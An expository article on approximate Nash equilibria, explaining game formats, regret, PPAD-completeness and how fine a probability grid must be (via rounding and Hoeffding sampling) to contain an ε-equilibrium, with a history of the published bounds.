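# Discretising mixed strategies to compute approximate Nash equilibria in normal-form, graphical and polymatrix games

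## What is an approximate equilibrium, and why compute one instead of an exact one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by switching alone. Researchers in algorithmic game theory study how a computer can find such an equilibrium and how long that must take.

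The strategies are usually random and described by probabilities, which vary continuously, so a computer cannot try them all. Discretisation replaces the continuous range with a finite grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The grid often does not contain the exact equilibria, so algorithms search it for approximate ones.

### Games and Nash equilibria

A game consists of n players, a finite list of at most m actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side.

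A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a profile is a list with one mixed strategy for each player. The players randomise independently. If the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's expected payoff (the average over the random choices) is pq + (1−p)(1−q), and the second player's is 1 minus that. If q is above 1/2, the first player does best by always showing heads, but the second player's best response to that is always to show tails, which makes q equal to 0. So no equilibrium has q above 1/2. The same reasoning excludes q below 1/2 and every p other than 1/2. At p = q = 1/2, either action gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2, so neither can gain by changing strategy, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

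Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. His proof adjusts a profile by adding weight to each action that would earn its player more than the current mixed strategy does, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from the set of mixed-strategy profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. Each player in that profile puts positive weight on some action that does no better than the player's average. If any other action had gained weight, rescaling would have reduced the weight on this one. So no action gained weight, which means no player can earn more by switching, and the profile is an equilibrium. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it.

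Nash also noted that no mixed deviation beats the best single action, because a player's expected payoff is a weighted average of what the single actions earn. To check a profile, a computer therefore only needs to try each player's m actions.

### Three ways to write a game down

The input to any of these computations is a description of the game, and its length depends on the format. A normal-form game is a table that lists one payoff for each player and each combination of actions. With n players and m actions each, the table has n·m^n numbers, so its size grows exponentially with the number of players.

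*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) introduced a shorter format for games in which each player interacts with only a few others. Its examples include salespeople who compete only with those in neighbouring regions, and machines in a network that balance load with adjacent machines. In a graphical game the players are the vertices of a graph, and each player's table covers only that player and its neighbours. If no player has more than d neighbours, the whole game takes at most about n·m^(d+1) numbers. (Many papers, including that one, write k for the size of the neighbourhood including the player, so k = d+1.) Any game can be written in this format by joining every player to every other, but the description is then as long as the normal form.

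A polymatrix game has an even shorter description, of about n·d·m² numbers. Each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, using the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. This form is less general. For example, a payoff that a player earns only when two particular neighbours both act is not a sum of pairwise payoffs, so no polymatrix game on the same players can express it.

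| Format | Numbers stored | With n = 20, m = 3, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal form | n·m^n | about 70 billion |
| Graphical | n·m^(d+1) | 43,740 |
| Polymatrix | n·d·m² | 1,080 |

"Polynomial time" means polynomial in the length of the input. An algorithm that takes 3^20 steps is therefore fast for a normal-form game with 20 players and three actions each, but far too slow for a polymatrix game with the same number of players and actions.

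### Regret, and two kinds of approximation

A player's regret at a profile is the most that player could gain in expected payoff by changing strategy alone. In a Nash equilibrium every regret is zero. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which every regret is at most ε. Suppose that in matching pennies the first player shows heads with probability p = 0.5 and the second with probability q = 0.6. The first player earns 0.5 but could earn 0.6 by always showing heads. The second player earns 0.5 with any strategy. The regrets are 0.1 and 0, so this profile is a 0.1-equilibrium.

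A well-supported ε-equilibrium is stricter, requiring every action that a player uses with positive probability to earn within ε of that player's best action. The drifted profile fails this test at ε = 0.1, because the first player shows tails half the time, and tails earns 0.4 against 0.6 for heads. It passes only when ε is at least 0.2. This threshold can exceed a player's regret by much more. If a player gives 99% of the probability to the best action and 1% to an action that earns 0.9 less, the regret is only 0.009, but the profile is not well supported for any ε below 0.9.

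Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives a polynomial-time method for converting any ε-equilibrium of an n-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 into a well-supported one with error √ε·(√ε + 1 + 4(n−1)). The loss in accuracy is considerable, since getting a well-supported 0.1-equilibrium of a two-player game this way requires starting with an ε of about 0.0004. That paper uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" only for the well-supported kind, while most work on grids uses the term for the weaker one.

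An approximate equilibrium of either kind leaves every player with only a small incentive to deviate, which is a weaker requirement than being close to an exact equilibrium. For example, a player may have two actions that earn 1 and 0.99 whatever the others do. Always playing the second action has a regret of only 0.01, but in every exact equilibrium this player always plays the first.

### Putting payoffs on one scale

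Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 100 leaves the exact equilibria unchanged but makes that player's regrets 100 times larger. Since a single ε bounds every player's regret, it means little unless the payoffs share a scale. If one player's payoffs run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, then with ε = 1 the first player can use any strategy, while the second player's regret can be at most a thousandth of the range. The usual remedy is to subtract each player's smallest payoff and divide by the range, so that everyone's payoffs run from 0 to 1.

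Finding a player's smallest and largest payoffs is easy when the game is given as a single table, because one pass through the entries finds both. In *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games*, Ortiz (2020) proved that it is NP-hard in general when the payoff is a sum of entries from several tables, each covering a group of players. The largest total may not combine the largest entry of each table, because a player who belongs to two groups has to take the same action in both. NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would also give one for many other problems where none is known.

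Finding a player's maximum payoff can be NP-hard, as map colouring shows. Suppose the player's neighbours are countries, their actions are three colours, and the player receives 1 for each bordering pair with different colours. The maximum payoff equals the number of borders exactly when three colours suffice for the map, and deciding whether they do is NP-hard. Polymatrix games avoid this difficulty because, once the player's own action is fixed, each neighbour appears in only one term of the sum. A computer can therefore pick the best action for each neighbour separately, reading each of the d·m² entries only once. For the wider class, Ortiz assumes that the payoffs already share a scale.

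### Equilibria that no fraction can express

One reason to accept an approximation is that the exact probabilities may be irrational, and so awkward to write down, even when all the payoffs are rational. Nash's paper contains the first example, a three-player poker game. The deck has equal numbers of high and low cards, each player is dealt one card, and the players take turns to pass or bet two chips. Nash eliminated most of the possible behaviours, solved the remaining equations and found a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. He added that analysing much more complex games might be feasible only with approximate computation.

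A smaller example comes from Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*. Their game has three players with two actions each, and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2. They first rule out every equilibrium in which someone plays a definite action. Each player must then be indifferent between the two actions, which gives three equations in the probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ of playing the first action:

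- 2x₂ − x₂x₃ = 1
- x₁ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ = 1
- 3x₁x₂ = 1

Eliminating x₁ and x₂ leaves x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0, whose only positive root is (√13 − 3)/2, about 0.303. The other two probabilities also contain √13. The square root appears because the equations multiply one unknown probability by another. With two players, each player's indifference depends on only one opponent, so the equations are linear, and a game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium.

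Kearns and colleagues concluded that no finite procedure that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the payoffs can compute exact equilibria of general games with three or more players. A computer can still store √13 exactly, as a root of a polynomial. But for four or more players, Orzech and Rinard construct games whose only equilibrium has probabilities that no formula with roots of any order can express. In their five-player game, the polynomials that define these probabilities have degree 26 and ten-digit coefficients. Such an equilibrium is awkward to store. It is also awkward to play, because the players have to draw random actions with exactly those probabilities.

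### PPAD and the cost of exactness

Exact computation appears to be hard even in two-player games, where irrational numbers are no obstacle. The evidence comes from complexity theory, which classifies the problem using a class called PPAD. NP-completeness, the usual label for hard problems, fits badly because much of the difficulty of NP-complete problems seems to come from the chance that no solution exists, and Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

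PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated in polynomial time into a problem called End of the Line. This problem concerns a directed graph whose vertices are all 2^b strings of b bits, which are too many to list. Two small circuits describe the graph. Given a vertex, one computes a candidate for the next vertex and the other computes a candidate for the previous one. There is an edge from u to v if the first circuit maps u to v and the second maps v to u. Every vertex then has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated points. The all-zeros string has an edge out and none in, so it starts a path, and the task is to find the other end of that path or an end of any other path. Following the path from the start always works but may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all circuits.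 A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it in polynomial time.

Daskalakis and colleagues showed that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD. They divided the space of profiles into a grid of small cells, whose corners have probabilities that are multiples of a fixed fraction, and used a known rule for stepping from one cell to the next. The cells are the vertices of a graph and the steps are its edges, and every point in a cell at the end of a path is an approximate equilibrium. They also proved the much harder converse, that End of the Line translates into finding an equilibrium of a three-player game. Within months Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that two-player games are no easier, contrary to what several researchers had conjectured. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and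 Teng, 2007) gives the full result, that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete.

Ortiz cautioned in an earlier, longer version of *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) that, for three or more players, the theorem must be stated for an ε that is exponentially small in the size of the game, because the probabilities in an exact equilibrium may be irrational.

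Researchers believe, but have not proved, that PPAD-complete problems are hard. If P = NP, they are all easy, because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of them. Proving that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that they are hard. In November 2026, Lance Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity) listed P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved.

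### Grades of approximation

A larger ε might take less computation to reach, and computer scientists classify approximation methods by how the running time grows as ε shrinks. N denotes the size of the input.

- A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, for example N^(1/ε). That is N^10 at ε = 0.1 and N^100 at ε = 0.01.
- A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is polynomial in 1/ε as well, for example N³/ε². Ten times the accuracy then costs a hundred times the work.
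- A quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme (QPTAS) has an exponent that grows slowly with the input. The standard example is a search by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta, which finds an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with m actions each in time m^(O(log m/ε²)), where the O hides a constant factor.

*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) summarises what is currently known for two-player games. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks like an inverse power of the size of the game, so there is no FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. When ε is a constant, quasi-polynomial time is enough.

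### The grid

The grid of resolution s for one player is the set of mixed strategies whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/s. Ortiz allows a different s for each player, but a common value is simpler. For matching pennies with s = 5, the available probabilities of heads are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which exclude the equilibrium at 1/2. If both players choose heads with probability 0.6, their regrets are 0.08 and 0.12, so the grid contains a 0.12-equilibrium. The grid with s = 101 also excludes 1/2, but if both players choose heads with probability 51/101, their regrets are about 0.005. How large s must be in general depends on ε and on the structure of the game.

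Each grid point divides a total probability of 1, in s equal units, among m actions. It can be represented as a row of s units and m−1 dividers, where the units before the first divider go to the first action, those between the first and second dividers go to the second action, and so on. The dividers can take any m−1 of the s+m−1 places in the row, so the grid has C(s+m−1, m−1) points, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With s = 100, there are 101 points for two actions, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five. A search over profiles has to combine the players' grids, so there are 10,201 pairs of strategies for two players with two actions each, and about 21 trillion for two players with five actions each.

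## How fine must a grid of mixed strategies be to contain an approximate equilibrium?

The number of grid points grows quickly with the resolution s, so a search should use the smallest s that guarantees an ε-equilibrium on the grid. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has at most m actions and d neighbours, then for any s of at least md/(2ε), every exact equilibrium has an ε-equilibrium close to it on the grid. The proof uses only elementary arithmetic, but the first published bound was exponential in d, and the most general published proof has a gap.

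### What a grid search can miss

A search over the grid can test for an ε-equilibrium by comparing each player's strategy only with other grid points. A player always has a best deviation that plays a single action with certainty, and this is a grid point, with probability s/s on that action and 0/s on the others. So if no player can gain more than ε by moving to another grid point, no player can gain more than ε by any deviation, and the profile is an ε-equilibrium of the original game. *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2008) describes the search using a larger game, in which each grid point is an action and players use only pure strategies.

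However, the larger game may have no equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees one only among all mixed strategies, and the grid omits nearly all of them. In matching pennies, the grid with s = 2 lets each player show heads with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, so it contains the exact equilibrium. With s = 3, the probabilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If both players choose 1/3, the first player earns 5/9 and the second earns 4/9, but each could earn 2/3 by switching strategy. The larger of the two regrets is 2/9, and no other pair of strategies on this grid has a smaller maximum regret. A search with ε = 0.2 would therefore succeed at s = 2 and find nothing at s = 3.

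The smallest regret on the grid in this game is (s+1)/(2s²) for odd s and zero for even s. Increasing s is guaranteed not to raise this regret only when the new s is a multiple of the old one, because the new grid then contains all the old points. In an unfamiliar game, nobody knows in advance which values of s give a grid that contains an equilibrium, so a useful guarantee has to cover every s above some threshold.

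### Rounding an exact equilibrium

The proof of such a guarantee starts from an exact equilibrium and moves each player's strategy to a nearby grid point. Rounding each probability to the nearest multiple of 1/s can produce numbers that do not sum to 1. For example, when s = 10, three probabilities of 1/3 each round to 0.3 and sum to 0.9.

The method of largest remainders avoids this. It multiplies each probability by s and rounds the products down to whole numbers, whose sum falls short of s by some number r. It then adds 1 to the whole numbers of the r actions that lost the largest fractions, and divides all the whole numbers by s. For example, if s = 10 and the probabilities are 0.46, 0.33, 0.21 and 0, the products are 4.6, 3.3, 2.1 and 0. These round down to 4, 3, 2 and 0, which add up to 9. The one remaining unit goes to the first action, which lost 0.6, so the rounded strategy is 0.5,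 0.3, 0.2 and 0.

An action with probability zero stays at zero. The lost fractions add up to r and each is below 1, so if r is positive, more than r actions lost something. The units therefore run out before reaching any action that lost nothing.

The total variation distance between the old and new strategies is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the same as the total probability that moves from some actions to others. In the example it is 0.04. In general, an action that lost the fraction f and then receives a unit ends up (1−f)/s above its original probability. The r actions that receive units lost the largest fractions, so these fractions average at least r/m, which is the average over all m actions. The total probability that moves is therefore at most

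r(1 − r/m)/s ≤ m/(4s),

where the right-hand side comes from setting r = m/2, the worst case.

A player's expected payoff from a given action depends only on the neighbours' strategies, which we can replace with their rounded versions one neighbour at a time. Each replacement moves at most m/(4s) of probability, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it changes the expected payoff by at most m/(4s). After all d replacements, the expected payoff has changed by at most δ = md/(4s).

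In the exact equilibrium, every action that the player uses earns the same amount V, and no action earns more. After the rounding, each action in use earns at least V − δ, because the player has not started to use any new ones, and no action earns more than V + δ. The difference is at most

2δ = md/(2s),

which is no more than ε when s ≥ md/(2ε). Every action in use is then within ε of the best, so the rounded profile is a well-supported ε-equilibrium and not just an ε-equilibrium. The player's own rounding adds nothing to the bound, because it only changes how often the player uses actions that are all nearly optimal.

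For two players with two actions each, the bound on the difference is 1/s, and matching pennies reaches it when s is odd. The available probabilities closest to 1/2 are then 1/(2s) away from it, and playing one side of the coin earns 1/s more than playing the other. So for well-supported equilibria of games this small, no better guarantee holds for every s.

### The three formats

In a normal-form game, every other player may affect a player's payoff, so d is n−1 and the grid needs s ≥ m(n−1)/(2ε). A graphical game needs only s ≥ md/(2ε), however many players it has.

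In a polymatrix game, the bound on s does not depend even on d. A player's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each neighbour. With the player's own action fixed, let R_j be the range of neighbour j's term, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. Rounding neighbour j's strategy changes that term by at most R_j·m/(4s), so rounding all the neighbours' strategies changes the payoff by at most m/(4s) times the sum of the ranges. If the ranges sum to at most 1, the change is at most m/(4s), and s ≥ m/(2ε) is enough. Extra neighbours add rounding errors but do not raise the m/(4s) bound, because the ranges must still sum to at most 1.

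The usual scaling of payoffs to between 0 and 1 already ensures that the ranges sum to at most 1. Each neighbour's action affects only one term, so the sum of the ranges equals the gap between the player's largest and smallest possible totals.

For a game with n = 20, m = 3 and d = 6, the requirements at ε = 0.1 are as follows.

| Format | Sufficient s | Value | Grid points per player |
|---|---|---|---|
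| Normal form | m(n−1)/(2ε) | 285 | 41,041 |
| Graphical | md/(2ε) | 90 | 4,186 |
| Polymatrix | m/(2ε) | 15 | 136 |

Players can also use different resolutions. Ortiz sets each player's s from that player's number of actions and the largest number of neighbours that any of the player's neighbours has. The player's own number of neighbours does not matter, because a player's rounding error affects only other players' payoffs. For example, in a star with ten leaves, the central player's neighbours are the leaves, and each leaf's only neighbour is the centre. With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, the rounding argument requires s = 100 at each leaf, because the ten leaves' errors add up in the centre's payoff, but only s = 10 at the centre.

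### Payoffs that add up over groups

Graphical and polymatrix games are special cases of the wider class in which a player's payoff is a sum of entries from several tables, each covering a group of players. Ortiz calls these graphical multi-hypermatrix games. For a player i, let R_C be the range of the table for group C and |C| the number of members, including i. The quantity that takes the place of d is

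W_i = the sum, over i's groups, of R_C·(|C| − 1).

When payoffs range from 0 to 1, a single group containing all n players gives W_i = n−1, as in a normal-form game, and a single group containing the player and d neighbours gives W_i = d, as in a graphical game. If every group is a pair, W_i is the sum of the payoff ranges, as in a polymatrix game. In an intermediate case, a player might belong to ten groups of three that share no other member, each with a payoff range of 0.1. This player has 20 neighbours, but W_i is only 2.

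Ortiz's theorem gives player j the resolution

s_j = ⌈2·|A_j|·max W_i / ε⌉,

where |A_j| is the number of j's actions, the maximum runs over the players i whose payoffs j affects, and the brackets mean rounding up. The theorem states that the grid point closest to any exact equilibrium is then an ε-equilibrium, provided that ε is below a ceiling that depends on the ranges and group sizes. "Closest" here means that the largest change in any single probability is as small as possible. For an ordinary graphical game the formula becomes ⌈2md/ε⌉.

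The formula uses the range of each table separately, which avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the range of a player's total payoff. The separate ranges can add up to more than the total's range, which makes the grid finer than necessary. In an extreme case, the entries of a player's two tables always cancel, so the total payoff never varies but W_i is still positive.

### How the bound came down

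Grids of this kind came into the study of graphical games in 2001 with Kearns and colleagues, who gave each player two actions. In the present notation, their theorem asks for

s ≥ 2^(d+3)·(d+1)·log₂(d+1)/ε,

apart from a second condition that matters only when ε is large. They stressed that the grid has to be exponentially fine only in the size of a neighbourhood and not in the total number of players.

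The exponential factor comes from how Kearns and colleagues added up the rounding errors. A player's expected payoff is a sum over the 2^(d+1) combinations of actions in the neighbourhood, with each payoff weighted by the probability of its combination. Their analysis bounded how much rounding could change any one of these probabilities, then multiplied by the number of combinations. But the probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot all change by that much at once. If each player's probabilities change by at most 1/s, the absolute changes over all the combinations total at most 2(d+1)/s.

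Ortiz (2002), in *Approximation Bound Refinement of KLS*, removed the exponential (the initials stand for Kearns, Littman and Singh). This three-page note, still for two actions, writes each exact probability as a grid probability plus an error and multiplies out the products. Some of the resulting terms contain one error, some two, and so on. Adding them up with the binomial theorem bounds the regret by

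(1 + 1/s)^(d+1) − 1,

which is about (d+1)/s when s is much larger than d. The required s is thus roughly proportional to d/ε. A player's table has 2^(d+1) entries, so the old requirement grew slightly faster than the table, while the new one grows only with its logarithm.

The note went online in 2003 among the materials for a course Michael Kearns taught at the University of Pennsylvania. Ortiz extended it to any number of actions and to sums over groups in 2014, and the journal version followed in 2020.

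Meanwhile, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had independently found the result for general games. Their paper is mainly about anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. They say in the introduction that it is not very hard to see that general games have a nearby approximate equilibrium on the grid, but that this had apparently escaped the researchers who first proposed discretisation. That remark is a little unfair to Kearns and colleagues, whose theorem already covers general two-action games if every player is a neighbour of every other, although only with an exponentially fine grid.

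Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also applied the finer analysis to exhaustive search. If the number of actions is fixed and the number of players n grows, the size N of the payoff table is exponential in n, so n is roughly log N. A grid of resolution about n/ε has (n/ε)^O(n) profiles, which is N^O(log(log N/ε)). Trying them all is therefore a QPTAS, but it is still far from practical. With ten players, two actions each and ε = 0.1, the table has 10,240 numbers, but the grid needs s = 90 and has about 4 × 10^19 profiles.

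The improvement is large even for small neighbourhoods. With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, the different bounds require these values of s:

| Bound | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues, 2001 | 5,120 | about 3.1 million |
| Ortiz, 2002 | 42 | 115 |
| Ortiz, 2014 and 2020 | 120 | 400 |
| Largest remainders, md/(2ε) | 30 | 100 |

Kearns and colleagues allow payoffs between −1 and 1. Rescaling payoffs from between 0 and 1 to this range doubles the permitted ε, so their figures could be halved, which changes little. An algorithm that has to try every combination of strategies for a player and three neighbours would check about 690 trillion combinations at s = 5,120 and 923,521 at s = 30.

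Ortiz's later formula gives larger numbers than the note of 2002 because its proof has to cover any number of actions and uses rougher estimates. The formula gives four times the requirement from largest remainders, and two steps in the proof each contribute a factor of two. First, the proof bounds the change in each of a player's m probabilities by 1/s, whereas under largest remainders the changes average at most half of that. Second, it multiplies out the products, as the note does, and doubles the main term to cover the terms with several errors, which do not arise when replacing one neighbour at a time.

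### A missing term in the general proof

The proof of the group theorem in Ortiz's 2020 appendix omits part of the rounding error. It compares player i's payoff at the exact equilibrium with i's payoff at the rounded profile, and splits the difference into one term for each non-empty set of players in a group. Claim 2 of the appendix then simplifies the sum by combining the term for each non-empty set of the other players with the term for that set plus i. The set containing only i has no partner, and the calculation drops its term, which is the change in i's payoff from i's own rounding. The 2014 version contains the same step.

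Matching pennies with s = 3 contradicts the claim. Rounding the equilibrium, where both players show heads with probability 1/2, to the grid point where both use 1/3 lowers the second player's payoff from 1/2 to 4/9, a difference of 1/18. The claim implies that the payoff would change by the same amount if only the first player's strategy were rounded and the second player kept to 1/2. That change is zero, because a player who shows each side half the time earns 1/2 against any opponent. The second player's regret at the rounded profile is 2/9, and the 1/18 that the claim leaves out is a quarter of it.

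The theorem is still true, and the argument that replaces one neighbour at a time proves it. Largest-remainder rounding always yields a grid point at which every probability has changed by less than 1/s. The closest grid point in Ortiz's sense must also keep every change below 1/s, so actions that had probability zero stay at zero. The player therefore uses no new actions, and the bound needs no term for the player's own rounding. The total variation distance is half the sum of at most m changes, each below 1/s, so it is below m/(2s). Adding up the errors group by group, with W_i in place of d, shows that Ortiz's resolution keeps every regret below ε/2, which is half the theorem's bound. The argument also works without the upper limit on ε.

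### Why the growth with d and m is necessary

No proof can remove the growth with d if the grid point nearest to every exact equilibrium must be an ε-equilibrium. To see why, take a star whose centre has actions A and B and whose d leaves each have actions 1 and 2. A leaf receives 1 if the centre plays A and 0 if the centre plays B, whatever the leaf does, so any mixed strategy is a best response for the leaf. Let each leaf play action 1 with probability just under 1/(2s).

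Action A gives the centre a payoff of 1 if at least one leaf plays action 1, and 0 otherwise. Action B gives a constant payoff, chosen to equal the probability that at least one leaf plays action 1. The centre is then indifferent too, so always playing A completes an exact equilibrium. But at the nearest grid point, every leaf plays action 1 with probability 0. A then gives the centre 0 while B still gives the constant, so the centre's regret equals that constant.

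With d = 10 and s = 50, the grid consists of multiples of 0.02, so a leaf probability of 0.0099 rounds to 0. Rounding therefore turns an exact equilibrium into a profile whose regret equals the constant, 1 − 0.9901^10, or about 0.095. The theorem guarantees a regret of at most md/(2s) = 0.2 in this case. When s is much larger than d, the regret in the star is close to d/(2s), so keeping it below a small ε requires an s of about d/(2ε). By the theorem, an s of d/ε is enough when m = 2. The bound's linear growth in d is therefore necessary, and its constant factor is at most about twice as large as it has to be.

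Growth with the number of actions is just as hard to avoid. Suppose one player has ten actions, is indifferent among them and plays each with probability 0.1. An opponent chooses between A, which yields 1 against any of actions 1 to 5, and B, which yields 1 against any of actions 6 to 10. Both have an expected payoff of 1/2, so always playing B is consistent with equilibrium. At s = 25, a probability of 0.1 is 2.5 units of 1/25. One of the nearest grid points gives three units to each of actions 1 to 5 and two units to each of the others. A then yields 0.6 on average and B yields 0.4. The opponent's regret from playing B is therefore 0.2, which is exactly the theorem's bound md/(2s) with m = 10 and d = 1.

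Both examples rely on rounding to the nearest grid point without regard to how the errors combine. In the star, all ten errors are in the same direction. If five leaves were rounded up to 0.02 and the other five down to 0, the chance that at least one leaf plays action 1 would be about 0.096, close to its value before rounding, and the centre would have no regret. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's rounding for anonymous games coordinates the players in a similar way.

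The star also has an equilibrium that lies on every grid, in which no leaf plays action 1 and the centre plays B. A search for one approximate equilibrium may therefore need far fewer candidates than one that has to represent them all. For graphical games, *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2013) gives a logarithmic bound on the number of actions that each player needs in some approximate equilibrium.

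## Can the required fineness stop growing with the number of actions?

The rounding guarantee requires a grid twice as fine when each player has twice as many actions. Some growth is unavoidable, but it can be much slower. For two players, a resolution just above 2 ln(2m)/ε² is also enough, so going from a thousand actions to a million less than doubles it. The proof draws grid points at random instead of rounding. This bound scales with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, so it improves on rounding only in games with many actions.

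### Replacing a strategy with a sample

Let x and y be the mixed strategies of players 1 and 2 in an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. Draw k actions independently from y, and let y′ play each action with probability equal to its share of the draws. For example, if y gives three actions probabilities 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21, ten draws might contain them 5, 2 and 3 times, so y′ would be (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). A separate set of k draws from x gives x′ in the same way.

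Strategies like x′ and y′ are k-uniform. Each of the k draws adds 1/k to the probability of the action drawn, so every probability is a multiple of 1/k. Conversely, any strategy whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k is a uniform choice from some list of k actions, so the k-uniform strategies are exactly the points of the grid of resolution k. Rounding and sampling are two ways to prove that this grid contains an ε-equilibrium, and a search can use whichever proof allows the smaller k.

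### Why a few draws are enough

Consider one action of player 1. Its expected payoff against y′ is the average of what it earns against each of the k draws. These k payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their mean is what the action earns against y. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that such an average misses its mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2kt²). With t = ε/2, this is

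2e^(−kε²/2).

The chance that at least one of player 1's m actions has an error this large is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2m·e^(−kε²/2). (This step is the union bound.) The total is below 1 when

k > 2 ln(2m)/ε².

Some list of k draws must then keep all m errors below ε/2, because otherwise the chance of failure would be 1. The argument does not identify this list. The same reasoning shows that a good x′ exists.

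The rest of the proof is the same as for rounding. The sampled strategies contain no new actions and every action's payoff has changed by less than ε/2, so the pair (x′, y′) is a well-supported ε-equilibrium. Each player's payoff is also within ε/2 of its equilibrium value.

Sampling needs so few draws because it only has to approximately preserve the payoffs of the m actions that the opponent has, and y′ can do this while being far from y. For example, if y is uniform over 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1, the bound requires 1,981 draws, so y′ leaves at least 8,019 actions unused and its total variation distance from y is at least 0.8. Rounding keeps that distance small, which approximately preserves the payoff of any action that an opponent could conceivably have.

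The log m comes entirely from checking those m possible deviations. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, also considered players who want only their equilibrium payoffs and agree not to deviate. For such players, k ≥ 5/ε² is enough for any number of actions.

### From one table to a two-player game

The technique goes back to Althöfer's *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994). Its central lemma states that, for an m-by-m table of numbers between 0 and 1, any weighted average of the columns can be approximated to within ε in every row by an average of order log m/ε² columns. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm for finding such an average.

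Althöfer applied the lemma to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Lipton and Young (2002) reached the zero-sum result independently in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, work that dates from 1994. Lipton and colleagues then proved the theorem for all two-player games, with k ≥ 12 ln m/ε².

Their constant is larger than the one derived above because their proof compares payoffs in several steps, some with an error allowance of only ε/4. The failure probabilities in the printed proof add up to less than 1 only when m is at least 66. The theorem still holds for smaller m, since 2 ln(2m) < 12 ln m for every m ≥ 2.

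Sources disagree somewhat about how much of this was new. Lipton and colleagues wrote that the step from near-optimal zero-sum strategies to general equilibria does not seem direct, while Ortiz wrote that their bounds follow immediately from Althöfer's. Both remarks are defensible for two players, because the zero-sum theorem alone is not enough but the lemma behind it is. Applying the lemma to player 1's payoff table, keeping only the columns that y uses, gives y′. Player 2's table gives x′ in the same way.

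### The cost of the search

There are m^k lists of k actions, so an exhaustive search over pairs of lists checks at most m^(2k) pairs. With k = 12 ln m/ε², that is m^(24 ln m/ε²), or m^(O(log m/ε²)). Each check takes about m² steps, so the search is a quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme (QPTAS). Lipton and colleagues believed it was the first subexponential algorithm for finding ε-equilibria. Later complexity results suggest that no method can do much better in the worst case.

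Skipping reorderings of the same list reduces the count to C(m+k−1, k) per player. With 100 actions per player and ε = 0.1, even the smaller bound gives k = 1,060, which still leaves about 10^291 pairs to check.

### More than two players

With three or more players, the sampled payoffs are no longer averages of independent numbers. If a player has two opponents and we take three draws from each, an action's expected payoff is an average over nine combinations. Each draw appears in three of them, so the nine payoffs are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly.

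Lipton and colleagues gave the bound k ≥ 3n² ln(n²m)/ε² for n players. Their two-player proof replaces one strategy at a time and gives each replacement a share of the permitted error. With n players, each share is about ε/n. Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of draws proportional to the inverse square of the error, so the smaller share multiplies the number of draws by about n².

Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha (2008), in *Approximate Nash Equilibria for Multi-player Games*, avoided dividing up the error by using McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of independent inputs if no single input can change the result by much. Here the inputs are the nk draws, and changing one changes a payoff by at most 1/k. This reduces n² to n and gives k > 2n ln(nm+n)/ε².

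Babichenko proved the order n log m bound again in 2013, by replacing each player with a population of k players who each take a single action. The mix of actions in a population represents the original player's mixed strategy. He presented the bound as an improvement on the n² of Lipton and colleagues, although Hémon and colleagues had already proved it. His new result was for graphical games, where only the draws of a player's d neighbours can affect that player's payoff. The factor n is therefore replaced by d, and the bound becomes 8d(ln n + ln m)/ε², which is of order log n + log m for fixed d.

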